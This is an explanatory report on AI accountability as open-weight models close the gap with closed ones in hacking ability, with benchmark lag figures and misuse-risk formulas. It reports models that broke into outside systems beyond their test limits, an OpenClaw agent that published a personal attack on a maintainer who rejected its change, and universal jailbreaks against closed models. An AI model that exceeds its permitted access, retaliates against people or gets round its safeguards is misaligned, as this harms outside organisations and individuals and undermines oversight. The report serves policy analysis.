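# Can accountability keep pace with the spread of AI capabilities?

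## What accountability is and what the spread of AI does to it

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a body to which the actor must answer for its conduct. For example, a minister answers to parliament, and a company answers to its regulator and the courts. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains such relations because its capabilities spread from the first developer to more and more actors, a process called diffusion. A few laboratories build the most capable models, and some months later other companies, foreign governments and private individuals have models that can do much of the same work. One such capability is finding and exploiting flaws in software, which defenders use to repair the flaws and intruders use to break in. A government knows whom to question about this capability when only two or three companies have it, but once many thousands of people do, it may not know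 who most of them are.

### Information, debate and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency is accountable. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, an audit office, a parliament or sometimes a single person such as a journalist. In the first of three stages, the actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor about the conduct and any gaps in the information. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

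Much of what people call accountability does not meet this definition. A company that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, which helps, but no particular body has to read the report and the company does not have to answer anyone who does. A government that orders companies to install a safeguard is exercising control, which need not involve any explanation. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He defines consequences broadly, to include a ruined reputation as well as a fine. They can also come indirectly, as when an ombudsman with no power to punish passes a finding to a parliament that can. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also has preventive value because people who expect questions later tend to adjust what they do now.

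### One break-in, two kinds of model

A case in Brussels in late 2026 has all three parts, none of them finished. It concerns closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service and whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay under the developer's control. In the summer of 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that during tests of hacking ability their models had reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October an office of the European Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Luca Bertuzzi's Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presented the affair as the first test of the EU's AI Act, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) added that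 lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations into intrusions at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at three other firms could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The disclosures and replies supply the information. The Commission's assessment and any further questions it leads to are the debate, and fines can enforce both. The obligation is the weak point. The companies themselves disclosed the incidents, and if the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the replies were largely voluntary.

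Suppose that somebody breaks into the same four firms with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and runs it on a rented computer under a false name. Information is the first part of accountability to fail, because the developer cannot see how a model is used once it has been downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can keep records of what users ask it to do. The four firms may well notice the intrusion, but the intruder holds the record of how the model carried it out and is unlikely to give it to the Commission.

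The Commission then has nobody to debate the break-in with. It could write to the model's developer, who could give a real account of how it trained and tested the model before release, but that account would not cover the break-in. Some consequences are still possible. Police can arrest an intruder they identify, and the law may give the developer duties of its own. But after an open release, nobody can cut off a user or change the model for all its users at once, as the developer of a closed model can. The Centre for Future Generations similarly says in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain such a model after release, and that others can retrain it to get round its safeguards.

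An early incident involving an AI agent comes close to this. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a prominent library for the programming language Python, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and the maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took its side. The attack was public, but for more than a week nobody could identify the operator, the person who had set the agent running.

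The OpenClaw case shows that misuse can be seen without being traced to whoever is responsible, which leaves a forum with nobody to question. It does not show the effect of open weights, because OpenClaw is an open agent, not an open-weight model. Such an agent can run on a closed model, whose provider might hold records that an investigator could request.

### Many hands

Even if investigators find the names, there may be too many of them. Suppose one company trained the model, another adapted it, a third wrote the agent software, a fourth rented out the computer, and a customer typed an instruction that was careless but not obviously criminal. Each contributed to the break-in, and each can blame the others.

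In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson does not accept the bleakest version of the problem, in which many people contribute to a harm and none can fairly be blamed. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and many officials who blame the complexity of their organisation meet both conditions.

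Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that if one person hadn't done something, someone else would have. If this excuse clears one person, he argues, it also clears each possible substitute, and then nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By that standard, a developer who releases a dangerous model cannot escape responsibility by pointing to a rival who was about to release a similar one.

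Thompson concedes that even after investigators have given every individual a due share of blame, the harm may still exceed the sum of the faults, as he thinks it did in the financial crisis and in large oil spills. He therefore proposes that organisations appoint named overseers, independent and well informed, to find and correct defects in their structure. If the overseers leave a defect in place, everyone will know whom to blame next time. He notes the irony that this response to the problem of many hands creates more hands. He also notes that independence can conflict with being well informed, since overseers often learn most from the insiders on whom they ought not to depend.

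Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, carried the problem over to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) set out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, she found it at four levels:

- Companies produce software without any one person responsible for all the decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write its parts.
- The finished program depends on other programs.
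- The hardware may be at fault instead.

She listed three barriers besides many hands: people treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", they blame the computer, and sellers own software while disclaiming liability for it. The OpenClaw licence contains such a disclaimer. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning worsens the problem of many hands because developers now reuse whole trained models as components, each built by many people.

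The standard solution for organisations is what Bovens calls corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation responsible as a single actor and leaves it to assign blame internally. This works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but not for the trainer, the adapter, the agent's author and the customer in the example, who belong to no common organisation and may never have met. Thompson's remedy has the same problem, because without a common organisation nobody can appoint the overseer.

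Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through reused components as a technical problem that engineers can address. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable regardless of effort. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Nguyen and colleagues mean unachievable while the arrangement persists. Changing the arrangement, for example with a rule that ties every agent to a registered operator, could restore accountability. They built their account from 15 papers and 27 interviews and applied it to OpenClaw using three public documents. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that such arrangements exist, but gives little indication of how common they are.

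### How widely power is spread, and how widely oversight

The spread of power does not necessarily cause oversight to fail, because the number of actors that hold a capability is separate from the number of bodies that oversee them. Oversight can be central, with one or a few authorities in control, or it can be distributed accountability, in which many bodies share the work and none controls the whole. Both forms exist where few actors hold a capability and where many do.

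| | One main overseer | Many overseers |
|---|---|---|
| **Power in few hands** | OpenAI and Anthropic before the European Commission | A European commissioner before courts and the press |
| **Power in many hands** | Makers of AI medical devices before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Users of sentencing software across the US states |

An actor who must answer to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum requires different information and applies different criteria, so an actor can satisfy one and fail another. Bovens's examples include Commissioner Edith Cresson, who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. The publicity also damaged her career, independently of the courts.

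The bottom row is the more instructive for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's three conditions to both cases in that row, and rates accountability as strong for AI medical devices regulated by the FDA and strained for sentencing software. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, and a public database collects reports of harm afterwards. Advisory committees provide debate, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its permission. The best-known sentencing product, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its maker keeps the method secret. Courts and journalists have examined it, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restricted how judges may use it, and several jurisdictions have limited or dropped such tools. But no body is responsible for collecting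 and investigating errors nationwide.

These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost says, and most of the FDA's devices are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still judge. Even so, the comparison suggests that a central overseer can work even when many parties hold a technology. Many firms make medical devices, but they all have to pass FDA review before they can sell them, whereas open-weight models face no such central check. The sentencing tools escaped scrutiny for reasons beyond the number of overseers. They are simple enough for any trained statistician to check, but trade secrecy and the absence of any duty to report errors kept the overseers short of information.

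### The narrow path and the test of keeping pace

Public debate often conflates the two questions. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025), a technologist known for his warnings about social media, drew two axes. Along the first, "Let It Rip", developers publish their models, governments deregulate and everyone gets the benefits. Harris expects this to end in chaos, with rising fraud, attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous new uses of biology. Along the second, "Lock It Down", heavy regulation leaves AI to a few trusted players. He expects this to end in dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth and power and states that watch everybody. Between them he sees a narrow path on which "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

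His first axis combines dispersed power with hardly any oversight, and his second combines concentrated power with concentrated oversight. Both extremes carry real dangers, but medical devices fit neither combination, so the dilemma is less strict than it looks, at least where someone can set up a required checkpoint.

The formula sets a goal but provides no mechanism for reaching it. It leaves open who measures an actor's power, who questions the actor, and what happens if the actor refuses to answer. Harris lists some first steps, including product liability standards and whistleblower protections, but these apply mainly to companies and their staff. Someone using a downloaded model alone has no colleagues to report them and may have no money to pay damages. Harris also reports that AI builders reason that if they don't build it, someone else will, an excuse that Thompson rebutted. As AI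 capabilities spread, the excuse becomes more tempting because it is more often true that someone else would build it.

"At every level" is also a demanding condition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with the risks of AI. The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. The spread of AI, however, moves power from developers towards users.

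Accountability keeps pace with the spread of a capability if, once the capability is common, society can see its misuse, trace it to a person or company, make them answer for it and punish them. If it can't do all of this, accountability passes the test only if society can withstand the harm. Bovens, who calls the first stage of accountability information, combines seeing and tracing, but this report separates them because of the OpenClaw incident. Answering corresponds to what he calls debate, and punishment to what he calls consequences, a term he uses broadly.

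Withstanding harm is not accountability, since a hospital whose computers keep running through an attack has protected its patients even if nobody finds the attacker. The test includes resilience because the other conditions will sometimes fail whatever governments do. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of an international assessment published in February 2026, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, and that the assessment gives a critical role to resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure. How well resilience can substitute for holding someone accountable depends on the harm. A firm can often restore its systems from backups after an intrusion, but a society can't undo an outbreak of disease that way, so it might pass the test for software attacks and still fail it for biological harms.

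The phrase "when the capability becomes common" implies a deadline. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By early December 2026 the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation into events made public that summer, even though the two companies involved were wealthy, had disclosed the incidents and had replied to its letters. If inquiries move this slowly, a capability can become common before the first inquiry into its misuse has closed.

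## Measuring how fast a capability spreads

One way to estimate how long a capability will take to become common is to work out when a small group will be able to afford it. Another is to count how many months open-weight models have taken to match closed ones in the past. Costs explain why capabilities spread, but the second method gives earlier dates.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

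*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) supplied the reasoning behind the cost method. A developer's investment of i dollars buys a budget b of compute, the computing work that goes into training a model. The paper writes this as b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware. The budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for the efficiency of the training algorithms. Performance therefore depends on the investment through both hardware and algorithms: p = f_a(f_h(i)).

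Both functions improve over time. According to estimates collected by Pilz and colleagues, the amount of computation AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

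As a result, a given level of performance becomes cheaper and more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they keep their lead and usually reach new capabilities first. But on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, the leaders have little left to gain and smaller developers catch up.

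The access effect allows a rough forecast. Suppose the first developer spends C dollars to reach a capability, the cost then falls by a factor of k every year, and a small group can spend B dollars. After t years the capability costs C / k^t. The group can afford it once this equals B, which gives

t = ln(C / B) / ln(k)

If a capability first costs $100 million and its cost falls to a third each year, it will cost $33 million after one year and $11 million after two, and will fit a $1 million budget after 4.2 years. These numbers are assumptions, but the rate is close to a historical one. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

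The wait depends on the logarithm of the initial cost, so a much more expensive capability doesn't take much longer to spread. If the capability first costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, the small group waits 6.3 years instead of 4.2. The wait is more sensitive to how fast costs fall. If they fell tenfold every year, the group would have the $100 million capability in two years.

In practice, the small group rarely has to train a model itself. Once one developer pays for the training and publishes the weights, everyone else pays only to run the model. At the same assumed rate, a developer with $50 million reaches the $100 million capability in under eight months. How fast the capability spreads therefore depends mostly on the budget of the richest developer that publishes its weights.

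The formula predicts when developers will reach a level of performance, and Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, rises smoothly, while a capability, the ability to do a practical task such as writing working programs, can appear abruptly. Nobody knows what C is for a capability until some model has it, so the forecast can only begin after the first developer has found that capability.

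### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the same fall in costs to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to know how fast the leaders are advancing can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Reaching that level may be enormously expensive at first, but the cost then falls, so each year the government has more developers and smaller machines to watch.

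Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

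Her distinction affects how to read any figure for the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag holds steady at six months, open-weight models never catch up with the frontier, but anyone can download each new capability six months after it first appears. A steady lag may reassure a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, but a hospital gets only six months' notice of each new kind of attack.

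### The lag in hacking ability

The British government tests models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks had four levels of difficulty: 18 suited a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February,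 at all four levels. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test required a model to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's experts built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking ability.

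Together, the tests give an estimated lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The network test can't show whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

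AISI also published what the models cost to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

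Serious attacks cost more but are still cheap. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the figures differ

Other estimates from 2026 range from two months to ten. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry used Epoch AI's separate hacking index to place GLM-5.3 that October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and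 Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to match GLM-5.2 with closed models of similar ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used another general index to calculate the lag of the leading open-weight models in December.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
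| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general capability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Which gap is larger evidently depends on the model and the tests.

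Some of the variation comes from when the analyst measures. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Beijing company Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Estimates made on release day therefore make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they usually are. The lag also varies by country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

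"Hacking" also covers several skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark for finding known flaws, but trailed both on a benchmark for turning flaws into working attacks. An analyst who used only the first benchmark would have concluded that there was no lag.

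Whether the questions are secret makes a larger difference. Developers can study a public benchmark and train their models on similar questions, or accidentally on the questions themselves. Both are much harder when the benchmark is private. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) gives a reason to believe the longer figure. It says that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmark scores, and that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores. However, private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

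A benchmark can also become too easy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages four benchmarks from the time of GPT-3.5 and sets the best result of the period to 100. On this scale, DeepSeek V3 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, at 94.1 against 95.5. Scores this close to the top leave little room for a better model to score higher.

For software attacks, AISI's range of four to seven months deserves the most weight, because AISI tested both kinds of model itself on tasks it had chosen. The upper end is probably the better guide to complete intrusions, which resemble the network test more than the short tasks.

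### Catching up with Claude Mythos Preview

AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat frontier models' latest jump. That jump came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. GPT-5.5 completed it in three.

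No open-weight model was close at first. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) rated Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

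The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger security but, again, no human defenders. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be luck, so the two models are best regarded as roughly equal. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42.

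Mythos 5 was at the frontier two months after Mythos Preview appeared, so a model that equals Mythos 5 has very probably matched the April jump too. If so, open-weight models needed about seven months to match Mythos Preview and five to match Mythos 5, which is within the range AISI had measured in July. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the model might otherwise have done better still. AISI tested the model without modifying it, but someone who retrains it may be able to restore some of that ability.

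Closed models have since improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so by early December. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would break into Zero Energy between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

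Such a forecast assumes that the next gap will take as long to close as the previous ones did. Past lags may be a poor guide because they come only from gaps that open-weight models have already closed. An advance that was unusually hard to copy would not lengthen the average until somebody copied it.

The forecast also measures the lag from a public release. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In that case, a capability takes longer to spread than the published lag suggests, but outsiders can't see when the spread began. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if the developer tells them. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it published the weights.

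### How distillation shortens the lag

Falling costs alone would not produce lags this short. If costs fall to a third each year, a developer who matches a rival after four months saves only about 30% of what the rival spent. Open-weight developers appear to save far more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but it seems unlikely to be wrong by enough to remove the difference in compute. Interconnects finds it surprising that closed developers, with so much more compute for training and research, have not pulled further ahead.

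One possible shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer skip much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned to solve such problems. The developer still has to build a capable model to train, and that model learns mainly about the subjects of the questions.

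The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of taking this shortcut by training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking, since the copied answers may have dealt mostly with general knowledge and programming.

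Moonshot denies copying and attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, sees Kimi K3.1 Pro as further evidence for the company's account, since it improved after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. This timing is evidence against the idea that open-weight models depend entirely on copying. But Moonshot could still have used answers it collected earlier, and it could have combined copying with original engineering.

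Interconnects argues that distillation helps Chinese developers but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. The hacking results fit this view, because Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up in the skill where The Decoder had suspected that copying left its predecessor weak. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, though nobody has measured how many, and open-weight models would probably still catch up later without it.

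### Who can run the model, and what it refuses

Few people could run a leading open-weight model at home. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take more than forty cards. Kimi K3's successor has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Most users would have to rent data-centre chips or pay a company that runs the model for them.

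A capability therefore becomes common in two stages. States, companies and well-organised criminals can use it privately as soon as the weights are available, because they can afford the machines. Individuals who want to run it on their own computers have to wait for a smaller model, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, and applies to hacking as well as to general ability, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos 5 by mid-2027.

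Lag figures compare only ability and leave out whether a model will help anyone who asks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. AISI similarly found that V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks but complied when AISI repeated the request, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none.

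Henry Papadatos of SaferAI has said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The best closed model is of little use to a would-be intruder if it refuses to help. An open-weight model several months behind may be the most capable one the intruder can use, so its release can matter more for crime than the release of a stronger closed model.

But closed models do not always refuse. Some prompts, known as universal jailbreaks, get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject. According to The Next Web, testers at Far.ai, also a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them that worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, a model from xAI. An intruder with a working jailbreak can use the closed model until the developer finds and fixes the weakness, instead of waiting for an open-weight model.

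## Estimating how risk grows with the number of holders

Even if hardly anyone with a dangerous capability would misuse it, somebody probably will once enough people have it. Let N be the number of holders, the people or organisations able to use the capability, and let p be the chance that any one of them tries to misuse it in a given year. Each holder refrains with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them tries is

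1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that p is 0.001, so each holder has a one in a thousand chance of attempting misuse in any year.

| Holders (N) | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Expected attempts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | About 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

With ten holders, a government would wait about a century on average for the first attempt. With 10,000, it should expect ten attempts a year. To bring the yearly chance of any attempt back down to 1%, it would have to reduce p to about one in a million.

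The more useful column depends on the harm. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so the chance of even one attempt matters most. For software intrusions, which already happen all the time, the expected number is more informative because it keeps rising after the chance of at least one nears 100%.

### Expected harm

Some attempts fail, and some successes do little damage. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage when it does, then the expected harm in a year is

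N × p × s × D

For example, suppose 1,000 holders each have a probability p = 0.001 of attempting to cause harm in a given year. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs $10 million, the expected harm is $1 million a year. With 10,000 holders, it is $10 million a year.

Central control lowers N by keeping most people from getting the capability. Accountability lowers p, because people who expect to be caught and punished are less likely to try. Resilience lowers s and D, since a well-defended network is harder to break into and good backups limit the damage from a break-in.

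The expected number of attempts is N × p, so accountability alone can hold it steady only if p falls by the same factor as N rises. When the number of holders grows from 1,000 to 10,000, accountability has to prevent nine out of ten of the attempts that would otherwise occur, just as investigators are losing track of who the holders are. However, p doesn't have to fall as far if other policies reduce s and D. Halving p, halving s and cutting D by 60% would together cancel a tenfold rise in N.

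These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the inputs for any AI capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates similar quantities for nine cyberattack scenarios, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Counting attempts separately allows for an intruder who attacks many targets, whereas p counts each holder at most once. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor in one of the scenarios, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

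The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. Diffusion and accountability mainly change the numbers of attackers and attempts, so their effects are especially hard to predict. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who all want the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each agent estimates the step's value, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, a single agent who overestimates its value badly enough will take it, and a larger group is more likely to include such an agent. The name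 comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

The formula is the same as before, but p is now the chance that an agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one. Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one agent takes the harmful step is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

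Publishing model weights fits this pattern. If ten developers have a model that can break into company networks and nine think publishing the weights would be reckless, the tenth can still publish them. There are few agents here because only developers count, but one developer's mistake can raise the number of holders from a handful to everyone who can afford to run the model.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer has a bias towards acting. They suggest several ways to achieve this:

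- **Sharing evidence and reasoning.** This can resolve disagreements, but it takes time, and the evidence may itself be dangerous to spread.
- **Allowing for the curse privately.** An agent can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, one of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1.
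- **Deferring to the group.** Agents can keep their own opinions but follow the law, a majority vote or their best guess at how a vote would go.

Biologists have used group deference successfully. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

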